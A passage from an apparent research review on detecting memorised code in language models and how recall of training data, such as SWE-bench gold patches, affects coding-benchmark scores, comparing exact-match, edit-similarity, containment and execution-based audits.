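| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 43.0% | 43.4% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 43.4% | 44.6% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 72.0% | 70.0% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | – | – | – | – | 42.3% |

The combined falls range from 6.0 to 14.4 points. New names account for most of the fall in the three models with separate results, and for DeepSeek they cause as large a fall alone as all four levels do together. Gemini has the largest fall, but Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 issues with the strongest evidence of leakage. They do not report its results on the other 200, which would have shown whether the fall is larger where recall is stronger.

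The agents also worked longer. More than 80% of the extra actions by GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek went into finding and understanding code rather than editing or testing it. In issue 11999, Django overwrites a developer's own `get_FOO_display()` method. With the original names, the agent searched for that pattern in the directory for database models, found the file at once and finished in 37 actions. In the disguised repository, it submitted the same patch but needed 217 actions.

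In that example, knowing the project saved the agent a long search. An experienced Django developer would have the same advantage, so the longer search is not evidence that the agent remembered this particular fix. Comparing the agent's patches with the gold patches would be a more direct test. SchrodingerRepo already translates every submission back into the original names, so exact match could be computed before and after the disguise, but Chen and colleagues report only pass@1.

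### Memory or fragility

Changes that preserve a program's behaviour can still make it harder to understand. For example, a class that handles database queries is harder to find if its name suggests ledgers. A model might do worse on the changed code for this reason alone.

In *RepoMirage*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on the same benchmark. They routed imports through chains of four extra files, moved constants into separate data files, and renamed the file that needed fixing while placing similar-looking decoys nearby. The average share of issues solved by eight models fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, and the average number of files they opened rose from 4.8 to 13.2. Li and colleagues attribute the fall to weak reasoning across files, without appealing to memorisation. These changes add work for anyone, so neither the lower score nor the longer search is a distinctive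 sign of memorisation.

*TREAT* (2025), a framework for testing how reliable code models are, offers more support for fragility. Changes that preserved behaviour lowered scores by 14.1% on average, but scores for reasoning models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly fell by 3% or less, even though those models had presumably trained on at least as much public code as the others. Misleading comments lowered scores the most, by 20%, and they can mislead a model whether or not it has seen the code before. Reasoning models might still recall the original code and then adapt it, so their stability does not rule out memory.

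SchrodingerRepo lowered scores even on a task with no patch to remember. On 144 questions about three repositories, GPT-5.4 mini's average score fell from 70.4 to 65.7, again mostly because of the new names, while DeepSeek's fell only from 73.0 to 72.4. GPT-5.4 mini's drop could reflect familiarity with the projects or difficulty with the new names.

Chen and colleagues answer the fragility objection by testing GPT-5.4 mini on 110 issues created after its release. If the disguise made issues harder in themselves, the model should have solved fewer of these too when they were disguised. It solved 17.27% both with and without the disguise.

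This is the right kind of control, and it makes a purely mechanical explanation, such as a faulty translator that breaks many of the agent's commands, less likely. But 17.27% is only 19 of 110 issues. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4 mini lost about 24% of the issues it had been solving. The same proportional loss here would be four or five issues, or about 4 percentage points, and the margin of error for this rate and sample size is about 7 points. An equally large effect could therefore have gone unnoticed. Chen and colleagues also ran this control on only one model, so it doesn't provide direct evidence about the 14.4-point fall for Gemini.

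The amount of work the model did supports their interpretation better than the pass rate does. With the disguise, GPT-5.4 mini took 76% more actions and had to read 255% more text on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 8% more actions and 22% more text on the newer issues. This is what one would expect if the model had been relying on familiar names. However, the two sets come from different projects, and larger or more complicated repositories could also take longer to search after renaming.

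As with GitBug-Java, new issues can come from projects the model already knows, so the control tests exposure to the issues more than exposure to the surrounding code. Comparing old and new issues from the same repositories would help separate the two kinds of exposure. If the disguise lowered pass@1 equally on both sets of issues, the cause would be familiarity with the project or difficulty with the disguised code. A larger fall on old issues of similar difficulty would be much better evidence that the model remembered their fixes.

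## Memorised code that exact match misses

A model can alter memorised code even when the task is unchanged. If it recalls a whole function but renames one variable or rewords a comment, exact match is 0. The exact-match rate, excluding matches that a model would also produce without having seen the code, is therefore a lower bound on how much of the tested code the model can recall.

### A copy with one new name

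Suppose a file in the training data contains this method, and the prompt ends after its first line:

```
def next_delay(self, attempt):
    delays = [2, 3, 7, 12]
    if attempt >= len(delays):
        return None
    return delays[attempt]
```

One model writes the same four lines but calls the list `waits`. Another keeps the name `delays` but fills the list with `[1, 2, 4, 8]`. The first model was almost certainly trained on this code or a copy of it, because the numbers 2, 3, 7 and 12 follow no obvious pattern. The second could easily have produced its list without training on this code, since programmers often double the delay after each failed attempt.

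Exact match is 0 for both outputs. Edit similarity is 0.86 for the renamed copy and 0.95 for the guess, so any threshold that accepts the copy also accepts the guess.

A model may change the names in copied code to fit those already used in the user's code. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) calls such copies domain adaptation and treats them as type 2 clones. Replacing every variable name with a placeholder before the comparison would make the first output identical to the original but leave the second one different. The paper's definition of type 2 also allows literals to differ, and a comparison that ignored both names and literals would match both outputs to the original.

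Another approach is to look for passages that two texts share. *ReproBAIT* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build AI tools for biology, measures how much of an agent's code consists of runs of at least 25 tokens that also appear in the original. *E2E-SWE* (2026), in which agents build whole codebases from a specification, splits each file into overlapping 12-token windows and calculates the share of generated windows that also appear in the original.

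These measures can find a copied function inside an otherwise new file, but they fail when renamed variables appear often. If a renamed variable appears every ten tokens, every 12-token window contains it and both measures fall to 0, although edit similarity by tokens is still 0.9. *ReproBAIT* also uses a language model as a judge to read the record of each run and look for several non-obvious details of the original code. It treats neither check as conclusive.

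### What a looser threshold costs

Meeus and colleagues gave two versions of OLMo-3-32B the signature of a function that builds the web address for a request to Baidu's translation service. Only one version had trained on the set of code that contained the function. That version reproduced the original almost completely, including the range from which it draws a random number, 32,768 to 65,536, but it moved one line and left out a conversion from number to text. The other version drew its random number from 1 to 1,000,000 and put the address together differently.

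The table compares both outputs with the original. BLEU measures how many runs of one to four tokens two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Version | Exact match | Edit similarity | BLEU | Test inputs with the same result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 0 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 100% |
| Unexposed | 0 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0% |

An edit similarity threshold of 0.8 would separate these two outputs. A threshold of 0.7 would accept both, and 0.9, roughly equivalent to the threshold Pappu and colleagues used, would reject both. Meeus and colleagues call an output near-verbatim if its BLEU score is at least 0.75, which the exposed version barely reaches.

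Lowering the threshold can greatly increase the number of chance matches. In the earlier example, an unexposed model agrees with the original at each token independently with probability 0.95. It matches a 50-token target exactly 7.7% of the time and makes at most five substitutions 96% of the time. If the probability per token is 0.86, the two rates are 0.05% and 28%.

Real models probably produce fewer near matches than this, because a model that writes one wrong token often continues differently. Measuring the true rate therefore requires unseen code.

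### An early check on generated tests

*An Empirical Evaluation of Using Large Language Models for Automated Unit Test Generation* (Schäfer, Nadi and colleagues, 2023) uses edit similarity to look for memorised code. Its tool, TestPilot, uses a language model to write tests for JavaScript packages. GPT-3.5 had been trained on code from GitHub, so it might have been reproducing the packages' own tests. Schäfer and colleagues compared each generated test with every existing test for the same package and kept the highest edit similarity, normalised by the length of the longer test. They took this measure, called maximum similarity, from Lemieux and colleagues, who had reported that clone-detection tools were poor at identifying code memorised by language models.

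Across 25 packages, 60.0% of the generated tests had a maximum similarity of 0.4 or less, and 92.8% had 0.5 or less. No test scored above 0.7 or was an exact copy.

The absence of exact copies is weak evidence that GPT-3.5 was not copying whole tests. TestPilot's prompt already contained each test's opening line, and the software then replaced the test's description with a generic one. Existing tests would rarely have the same opening line, so even a perfect copy of a test's body would not have been an exact match. But unless the test was very short, such a copy would have had an edit similarity well above 0.7, so the similarity scores are much better evidence.

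Scores between 0.5 and 0.7 are harder to interpret. In one pair that scores 0.62, both tests throw an error and catch it, but the generated test checks the error's message while the existing one checks its stack trace. Schäfer and colleagues conclude that the 7.2% of tests above 0.5 are no cause for concern, but one example is weak support for that. Five of the packages came from GitLab, another hosting site, and were probably not in the training data. No generated test for these packages scored above 0.5, so they provide no evidence that higher scores occur without memorisation.

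### Adding up the probability of near copies

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, by Cooper and colleagues, provides the most detailed measurements of what verbatim matching misses, though for prose and emails rather than code. As in the standard extraction test, they gave a model the text before a 50-token target, but they calculated the total probability of all continuations within five token edits of the target.

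For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B had a 14.3% chance of producing the exact target. Its greedy output, which differed slightly from the target, had a probability of 14.8%, and a third version had 6.7%. Sampling from the model would therefore produce one of these three near-identical passages about 36% of the time, and there were many other near-identical versions.

Checking every possible version is impractical. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion sequences differ from a 50-token target by at most two substitutions. Random sampling is also slow, because a reliable estimate of a probability near 0.1% takes about 100,000 samples. Cooper and colleagues instead adapted beam search, which follows several promising continuations at once:

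1. Extend each stored continuation with each of its 40 most probable next tokens.
2. Multiply the probabilities to get a score for every extended continuation.
3. Keep the 20 most probable and repeat.
4. At the fiftieth token, keep all the candidates, of which there can be 800.
5. Add up the probabilities of those within five edits of the target.

The sum is a lower bound because the search may have dropped other near copies. For the *Gatsby* passage, the sum is 71.6%, five times the probability of the exact target. The search takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples.

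The search works because a continuation has to stay close to the model's first choices to have a substantial probability. Any other token has a probability of at most 0.5, so ten of them would push the continuation's probability below 0.1%, the minimum for counting a sequence as extractable. A faster version of the search also drops any continuation that can no longer finish within five edits.

The table shows the extraction rates for OLMo 2 32B on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data.

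| Method | Identical to the target | Within five token edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Beam search | 1.42% | 2.57% |

Allowing five edits raises the greedy rate by a factor of 2.7. The increase for beam search is smaller because beam search already finds exact targets that greedy decoding misses. Calculating each target's probability directly gives a verbatim rate of 1.61%, so beam search still misses some.

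The looser criterion caused few false alarms. Among 5,000 passages from Wikipedia pages created after the cut-off date, beam search flagged two with exact matching and five (0.1%) with the edit allowance. All five contained older text, such as a standard description of Philippine provincial elections that appears on about 80 pages.

Exact matching barely detects some memorised passages. Of the 4,324 overlapping passages from *The Great Gatsby* that were extractable from Llama 2 70B within five edits, 1,606 were not extractable verbatim. For one of these, the model's version differed from the book only in the spacing around a dash, and the model had a 77.7% chance of producing that version or another near copy.

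The advantage of allowing edits shrinks when the probabilities are very low. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, allowing five edits raised the share of *The Da Vinci Code* that Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce within 100,000 attempts per prefix from 12.3% to 18.7%. At the much lower probability threshold for evidence of memorisation, the near-verbatim figure was 51.5%, below the verbatim figure of 68.5%. The near-verbatim figure can be lower only because the beam search misses many improbable sequences that a direct calculation includes.

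A limit of five edits also suits code less well than prose, because it would allow a wrong operator or number but exclude an otherwise perfect copy in which a renamed variable appears six times.

### Code that behaves like the original

A model might also remember what a function does and write it in a completely different way. Meeus and colleagues call this functional memorisation. They count a function as functionally memorised if the exposed model's version meets three conditions:

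- It behaves like the original on at least 80% of test inputs.
- Its BLEU score against the original is below 0.75.
- The unexposed model's version does not behave like the original.

The third condition applies the idea of counterfactual memorisation to behaviour.

The experiments used four open models: the 32-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-3, StarCoder and CrystalCoder. For OLMo-3, the unexposed model was a checkpoint from the end of the main training, and the exposed model was one from after a further stage that included the tested code. StarCoder's unexposed counterpart was StarCoderBase, the same model before its additional training on Python. The OLMo-3 experiments covered Python, Java, C, Rust and Go, with 5,000 functions in most sets.

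The language model used to select the functions kept only those it classified as the internal logic of a real product or service, such as pricing rules or operating limits. Only 7% to 10% of the functions it screened qualified. The results therefore apply to code whose owners might want to protect it, not to all code in the training data.

Running such functions is difficult because most depend on other files, web services or objects. Meeus and colleagues gave each function to a coding agent, Claude Code with the model Opus 4.7, which worked through these steps:

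1. Read the original function and its source file, and design ten varied inputs without looking at the models' versions.
2. Build an environment in which the original runs, with stand-ins for missing services and objects.
3. Run the original and both models' versions on each input.
4. Record everything that another program could observe, including return values, errors, changes to objects, printed text, files and calls to other services.
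5. Calculate the share of inputs for which each version matches the original in all these respects.

Meeus and colleagues accepted a result only if at least eight inputs worked, and if those inputs ran at least 80% of the original's lines and led to at least two different outcomes. About 90% of the functions passed, but only 80% of those in Rust did. With the agent, 90.2% of the functions in one Python set gave a usable result, compared with 12.8% when Opus 4.7 wrote the inputs and missing definitions without being able to experiment and had only one chance to correct an error.

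In one example, the original function contains fixed values for particular cities. The exposed OLMo-3-32B wrote a completely restructured function with a BLEU score of 0.26, but it gave the same result as the original on 80% of the inputs. The two differed where one raised an error and the other returned 0.0, which the 80% threshold is meant to allow. The unexposed model's version never matched the original's results. Fixed values like these are hard to work out from a function's name, so the exposed model's match is good evidence of memorisation.

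### How often the two audits find memorised code

Meeus and colleagues first measured near-verbatim copying. On CraneCode, a set of filtered and rewritten Python code, the exposed OLMo-3-32B reproduced 1.6% of the functions near-verbatim, and the unexposed one reproduced 1.2%. Only 0.5% of the functions were reproduced near-verbatim by the exposed model but not by the unexposed one.

In a set of 5,000 functions, these rates are about 80, 60 and 25 functions. An audit of the exposed model alone would have reported about three times as many functions as the comparison supports. The unexposed model may have seen nearly identical code earlier in its training, so the other 55 or so are not necessarily guesses.

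The next table shows how many functions met all three conditions for functional memorisation.

| Exposed model | Reproduced in behaviour but not in text |
|---|---|
| OLMo-3-32B | 1.0% to 3.4% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.7% to 2.8% |
| StarCoder and CrystalCoder | 0.3% to 0.5% |

The ranges for OLMo-3 cover different sets of code. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the rate was 3.4% in C and Rust and 1.7% in Java and Go. StarCoder and CrystalCoder may have lower rates partly because they are weaker models that write fewer working functions of any kind.

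For OLMo-3-32B, the two audits mostly flagged different functions. Text comparison missed 92.2% of the functions that execution flagged, and 66.9% of the functions that text comparison flagged did not behave like the original. If both percentages refer to the same pool of functions, execution flagged about four times as many as text comparison.

Some of the 66.9% are real cases of copying. In one example, the exposed model reproduced almost word for word a method that spreads dust across a grid. Its version overwrites some cells where the original adds to them, so it matched on only 70% of the inputs and failed the 80% threshold. A developer worried about copied wording would want to know about this case, while one worried about leaked business rules might care more about the functions that can be detected only by running the code.

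The execution results also contain some noise. Meeus and colleagues repeated the tests with other agents and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.79 between the agents' scores. They consider this strong agreement, given how freely each agent could design its tests. But few functions behave like the original, so the agents could still disagree about a sizeable share of those that do.

### Cheaper ways to find matching behaviour

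The agent took about two minutes per Python function and more than four for Rust, so Meeus and colleagues tested whether quicker methods could replace it. They used the exposed OLMo-3-32B's outputs on CraneCode, 1.97% of which behaved like the original. They set each method's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of the other outputs.

Text scores, including edit similarity and BLEU, detected 26% to 29% of the matching functions. The best language model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a prompt asking whether two functions encode the same logic, detected 68%. Measures based on syntax trees or embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) performed worse than the judges.

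The table converts these rates into expected numbers for 10,000 functions, of which 197 would behave like the original.

| Method | Matching functions found | Functions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Text scores | 51 to 57 | 98 |
| Best judge | 134 | 98 |

Even with the best judge, about four in ten flagged functions would be false alarms. Running only the flagged functions would be a sensible compromise. It would cut the agent's work from 10,000 functions to 232 but miss 63 of the 197 matches.

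The judge's performance also depended heavily on its prompt. With other prompts, Sonnet 4.6 found as few as 37% of the matches. The 68% figure is the best of several results and is based on only about 90 matching functions. Its margin of error is therefore about 10 percentage points, which is too small to account for the judge's lead over text scores.

### Duplicates in wording and in meaning

Repeated passages are easier to extract verbatim, and Meeus and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in behaviour. They searched OLMo-3's later training data for textual near-duplicates, which share many five-token sequences with a function, and semantic near-duplicates, which have embeddings very similar to the function's but share less of its wording. The table gives the average number of each kind per Python function, grouped by what the exposed 32-billion-parameter model produced.

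| Exposed model's output | Textual duplicates | Semantic duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Similar text | 4.76 | 54.66 |
| Similar behaviour only | 0.89 | 83.17 |
| Neither | 0.22 | 13.78 |

In a regression using both counts, Meeus and colleagues found that textual duplicates were the main predictor of similar text and semantic duplicates were the main predictor of similar behaviour in all five languages. A model trained on the same logic in dozens of forms would plausibly learn the logic without becoming more likely to produce any one wording.

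But a function may also have many semantic duplicates because it does something common, which a capable model could write without remembering any particular version. The groups in this analysis depend only on the exposed model's output, so they include functions that the unexposed model could also reproduce. Meeus and colleagues suggest removing semantic as well as textual duplicates from training data, but they did not train a model on such data to see whether functional memorisation would fall.

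### Memory or better programming

Meeus and colleagues acknowledge that some of the difference may come from improved coding skill, as in any comparison between an earlier and a later checkpoint. This matters more for behaviour than for exact text, because greater skill makes a model more likely to write a function that works like the original but gives no particular reason to expect the same wording.

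They tried to limit the problem by leaving out each function's own description and selecting functions with specific logic. These precautions work well for the fixed city values, but less well when the preceding code and the function's name make its purpose clear. The unexposed OLMo-3-32B still reproduced the behaviour of up to 6.3% of the functions in C.

The comparison can also understate memorisation, because much of the tested code, apart from CraneCode, had already appeared in OLMo-3's main training data.

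## Recall of original code by current models and its effect on scores

The strongest commercial models rarely have a counterpart that was not trained on the code being tested, like those Meeus and colleagues used. Researchers instead test these models on code that was very probably in their training data, and compare the results with those for other code or other models.

Most of this work uses SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 issues come from only twelve Python projects. A model normally receives the text of an issue and the repository as it was before the fix, and its patch must pass the project's tests. Epoch AI, a research group, says that the benchmark mainly tests whether a model can fix simple bugs in well-known projects. In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 solved 95% of the issues and Claude Mythos 5 solved 95.5%.

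### Naming the file without seeing the repository

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) asked ten OpenAI and Anthropic models to name a file that the gold patch changes. The models received only the project's name and the issue text, far less than the benchmark normally provides. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of the SWE-bench Verified issues. According to the abstract, models reached at most 53% on projects outside SWE-bench, although the paper's chart shows slightly higher figures for two models.

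The table gives the charted results for o3 and the average for all ten models.

| Issues | o3 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 67% |
| Other issues from the original SWE-bench | 69% | 64% |
| Newer issues from the same projects | 59% | 50% |
| Issues from seven other popular projects | 55% | 50% |

Liang and colleagues conclude that models have memorised individual issues and are also biased towards SWE-bench's projects, and they consider the bias the more dramatic pattern. But on average, models did no better on newer issues from those projects than on issues from other projects, so their advantage is specific to the older issues. Memorisation would explain this, but so would a difference in difficulty, for example if newer issues more often concern recently added files.

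A model can get some answers right without remembering the issue. One issue reports a problem with `RidgeClassifierCV`, a class in the `linear_model` part of scikit-learn, and a developer who knew the library could probably guess the file. Other issues contain the path. Liang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without issues that mention a file path or an import statement. The rate for o3 fell to 70% on SWE-bench Verified and 47% on the other projects, so the gap remained.

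Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, ran a similar test on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their main measure is stricter because the model must name every file that the fix edits. Given only the issue text, the two models named every file for 65% and 63% of the SWE-bench Verified issues. Their scores were only 12% on BeetleBox, a collection of bugs from other projects, and 8% to 19% on SWE-rebench, a benchmark whose developers keep adding new issues.

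These gaps look larger than they are, because naming every file a fix edits is harder when there are several. The table shows how Claude 3.5 Sonnet did when it had to name only one of them.

| Issues | All files, from issue text | At least one, from issue text | At least one, with a list of the project's files |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 65.0% | 72.8% | 83.6% |
| BeetleBox | 12.2% | 43.0% | 68.6% |
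| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 17.4% | 34.9% | 87.2% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 12.0% | 34.0% | 74.0% |

The model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified is more than five times its rate on BeetleBox in the first column of results, but only 1.7 times in the second. The model found at least one correct file for a third or more of the issues in every set, so Prathifkumar and colleagues go too far when they say that the task should be logically impossible with so little context.

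The January 2025 issues provide the most useful comparison. With a list of files, the model did slightly better on them than on SWE-bench Verified, so they were not harder to understand. Without the list, its success rate fell by 52 points on the January issues but by only 11 on SWE-bench Verified. The model had evidently learned where files are in SWE-bench's projects. But those projects are unusually well known, and a model can learn their layout without memorising any fixes.

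### Writing the missing functions

Reproducing code is more direct evidence of memorisation than naming a file. Liang and colleagues took the file with the bug and deleted every function that the gold patch changes. They then asked the model to write those functions from the rest of the file, the issue text and the functions' names, without access to the repository.

Five-token overlap is the share of five-token sequences in a model's output that also appear in the developer's fixed functions. Claude 4 Opus had the highest overlap on SWE-bench Verified, at 34.9%. Its overlap was 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects, 18.1% on RefactorBench, a set of code-restructuring tasks, and 13.9% on seven other popular projects. GPT-4.1 did not show this pattern. Its overlap was 8.3% on SWE-bench Verified and 11.5% on a set of C# issues.

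A model can match a common line such as `if value is None:`, which is five tokens long, without having memorised it, so the evidence for memorisation is the difference between the sets rather than the 34.9% itself.

A model could also score well by remembering the function from before the fix, because most fixes leave most of a function unchanged. To test for this, Liang and colleagues subtracted the output's overlap with the buggy version from its overlap with the fixed one. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 4 Opus's output was 6.2 percentage points closer to the fixed version. On newer issues from the same projects, it was about 2 points closer to the buggy version. Skill should move the output towards the fix in both sets, so this reversal is better evidence that the model remembered fixes, though the effect is much smaller than the headline figure suggests.

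Liang and colleagues also ran an exact-match test. They gave models the code just before each change in the gold patch, without the issue text, and had them continue for as many lines as the patch changed. An issue counted as a match if the model reproduced at least one changed block exactly. The share of issues that matched ranged from 11.7% for o3-mini to 31.6% for Claude 4 Opus.

The match rate of nearly a third may overstate how many fixes Claude 4 Opus had memorised. Some changed blocks may be a single obvious line, and a patch with several blocks gives the model several chances to match. Liang and colleagues report this test only for SWE-bench Verified, so there is no rate of chance matches to subtract. Long matches would still be hard to explain by skill, because without the issue text the model has no indication that anything needs fixing.

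### OpenAI's search for recalled patches

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and has since stopped reporting scores on it. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives an audit of GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview as one reason.

GPT-5 received each issue's identifier, description, gold patch and tests, and had 15 turns to question the tested model and get it to reveal details that the prompt did not contain. GPT-5 could vary its questions and instructions, and could also supply the first words of the answer. A judge model rated how much new information each answer contained. A second check assessed whether GPT-5 had revealed too much itself, and people reviewed the strongest cases that OpenAI published.

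For some issues, each of the three models reproduced the gold patch or exact details of the issue, but some of the published examples are stronger evidence than others.

Gemini's example is the most convincing. Given only the identifier `django__django-11099`, it wrote a patch that replaces `$` with `\Z` in two patterns for checking usernames. The changed lines and the line numbers are all correct. The change is a standard fix for a pattern that accepts a trailing newline, but the identifier gives no clue to the file, the bug or the line numbers.

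Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced two lines of comments and four lines of code from the astronomy library Astropy word for word. The gold patch deletes these lines, so they were in the library before the fix. GPT-5's question had also said what the fix was meant to stop. The match is therefore strong evidence that Claude Opus 4.5 remembered Astropy's old code, but much weaker evidence that it remembered the fix.

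The audit shows that recall happens, but not how often. GPT-5 had the answers and up to 7,500 turns with each model, and OpenAI published a few of the most striking results. It did not report how many issues produced strong evidence of recall, or how often the same procedure would produce such evidence for issues newer than the models. The recall experiment by Chen and colleagues gives a rate, but it also lacks newer issues for comparison.

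OpenAI ran the same search on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that it now recommends. It found fewer and milder cases, and no model produced a complete gold patch. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revised version of that benchmark, stops agents from looking up fixes during a test. It can't stop them from recalling fixes they saw in training, and all of its fixes are older than the models tested.

### A recalled Django fix, line by line

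OpenAI's example for GPT-5.2 is `django__django-11451`. Django's login method queried the database even when `username` was `None`. GPT-5 gave GPT-5.2 the identifier and a hint that the method shouldn't make a query in that case. GPT-5.2 then named the correct file and method and wrote a patch.

The table shows the first lines of the method's body after each patch, with a plus sign before the added lines.

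| Line | Gold patch | GPT-5.2's patch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `if username is None:` | `+ if username is None or password is None:` |
| 2 | `username = kwargs.get(UserModel.USERNAME_FIELD)` | `+ return` |
| 3 | `+ if username is None or password is None:` | `UserModel = get_user_model()` |
| 4 | `+ return` | `if username is None:` |
| 5 | `try:` | `username = kwargs.get(UserModel.USERNAME_FIELD)` |

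The two added lines are identical, but GPT-5.2 puts them at the start of the method, before the code that looks for the username under another name. Its patch also shows `UserModel = get_user_model()` at a point where the real method does not have it.

The order matters because Django lets a project identify users by a field other than `username`, such as an email address. Suppose a site calls `authenticate(request, email="ana@example.com", password="secret")`. At first `username` is `None`, because the address was passed as `email`. With the gold patch, the method copies the address into `username` before checking for missing values, so it goes on to check the password. With GPT-5.2's patch, the method returns immediately because `username` is still `None`, so Ana can't log in even with the right password.

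The lookup on the last two lines of GPT-5.2's version can never do anything useful, because the method only reaches it when `username` already has a value. The two versions behave the same for calls that pass `username` directly. Both also skip the database query when there is no username under any name, which is the behaviour requested in the issue.

Exact match is 0 for the whole patch. Comparing only the added lines would give a perfect score, even though one version breaks logins. But edit similarity for the lines before `try` is 0 if each line counts as one unit, because turning the gold patch's four lines into GPT-5.2's five takes five edits.

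OpenAI says that GPT-5.2 produced the exact gold patch, but only the added lines match. The hint contained half of the new condition. The other half, `password is None`, is a sensible check that the model could have remembered or worked out, and many programmers would put it at the start of a method. This example is therefore weaker evidence of recall than Gemini's.

### Whole repositories written from a specification

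It is hard to tell recall from a good guess when a fix is only two lines long. *E2E-SWE*, which researchers at Meta published in October 2026, requires much longer outputs. Each of its 186 tasks gives an agent a written specification and an empty folder, and the agent must build a project that passes hidden tests. The specifications describe real GitHub projects, half of which have more than about 7,400 lines of code. The agents have no network access, so they can't download the originals.

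The benchmark measures recall with the overlapping 12-token windows described earlier. Its score, called containment, is

containment = |G ∩ R| / |G|

where G is the collection of windows in the generated code and R is the collection in the original project. A repeated window counts as a match only as often as it appears in the original.

Containment gives credit for partial copying, whereas exact match would be 0 for nearly every project of this size. Suppose an agent copies a 100-token file but changes one token in the middle. The file has 89 windows of 12 tokens each, and the change affects 12 of those windows, so containment is 77/89, or 87%. Exact match is 0, and token-level edit similarity is 0.99.

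Containment also ignores most changes of order and doesn't penalise missing code. An agent that copied only the first half of a file would have a containment of 100% but an edit similarity of 0.5. High containment therefore means that most of what the agent wrote matches the original, but the agent may not have reproduced the whole project.

The table shows each model's average solve rate over four runs and its containment from a single run. It covers the five models that exceeded 50% containment on at least one task and two that did not.

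| Model | Tasks solved | Highest containment | Tasks above 50% | Tasks above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.3% | 98.38% | 30 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.7% | 97.77% | 25 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.9% | 98.49% | 24 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 42.3% | 94.52% | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.1% | 91.87% | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22.6% | 33.34% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.2% | 14.35% | 0 | 0 |

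The highest containment for each of the six other models was below 32%.

All 13 models worked from the same specifications, so each serves as a baseline for the others. If a specification dictated the code, or most programmers would write it in nearly the same way, every capable model should have high containment on that task. GPT-5.6 Sol solved almost as many tasks as Claude Fable 5, but no more than 14.35% of its code for any task matched the original. Eight models stayed below 50% in all 1,488 of their attempts. Matching more than half of a project's windows is therefore very rare without recall, but Fable 5 did so on 30 of 186 tasks.

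GPT-5.6 Sol, the baseline here, may have trained on the same projects without reproducing their wording, so its low scores don't show that they were absent from its training data. Its maximum score is also an imperfect estimate of how often Claude would match by chance, because Claude might write in a style closer to the originals. That could explain a gap of a few points, but not a project in which 98% of the windows match.

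In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) found much less overlap between agents' successful patches and gold patches. They measured the Jaccard similarity of the added lines (shared lines divided by all distinct lines). It averaged 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4 on tasks that restructure existing code, but only 0.08 to 0.11 for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 on tasks that ask for new tests.

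The restructuring patches score 0.35 and 0.51 for overlap with the gold patches' added lines. If two patches are the same length, these scores mean that they share about 52% and 68% of those lines, more than the third to a half that Raghavendra and colleagues report. The agent can produce much of this overlap without remembering the fix, because restructuring often moves code that it can already see. The low overlap on new tests, where there is less code to move, fits that explanation.

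These results don't conflict with *E2E-SWE*, in which Claude Opus 4.6 also stayed well below 50%. Raghavendra and colleagues deliberately chose projects whose licences make them less likely to be used in commercial training data. Average similarity can also hide a few copied patches, so counting patches with similarity near 1 would be more informative.

### Does recall raise scores?

The best evidence that recall can affect scores comes from models much weaker than current ones. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, searched public training data for the solutions to two sets of short Python problems, MBPP and HumanEval. For each solution, they slid a window of the same length along the training files and used edit similarity to find the 500 closest passages. They then compared the structure of those passages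 with that of the solution, so that renamed variables would not hide a copy. They counted a problem as seen if either comparison gave a perfect score.

By this definition, StarCoderBase's training data contained solutions to 104 of the 500 MBPP problems. The largest version of the model solved 71.2% of those problems and 33.8% of the rest. To check whether the 104 problems were easier, Riddell and colleagues tested CodeGen-NL, a model trained on different data. It solved 11.5% of them, compared with 19.6% of all 500, which suggests that the 104 were, if anything, harder.

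Leaving out the seen problems lowers StarCoderBase's overall score from 41.6% to 33.8%. HumanEval is less informative because StarCoderBase had seen 31 of its problems, including 16 of the 20 that CodeGen-NL had seen, so neither model is a good control for the other.

The structural comparison sometimes counts a solution as seen in training when the matching code does something different. It gave a perfect score to a function that counts values of at most zero, although the solution counts values of at least zero. Seeing similar code in training also didn't guarantee a correct answer. The training data contained at least ten programs similar to the solution for adding n, n − 2, n − 4 and so on, yet StarCoderBase wrote a function that added every whole number below n.

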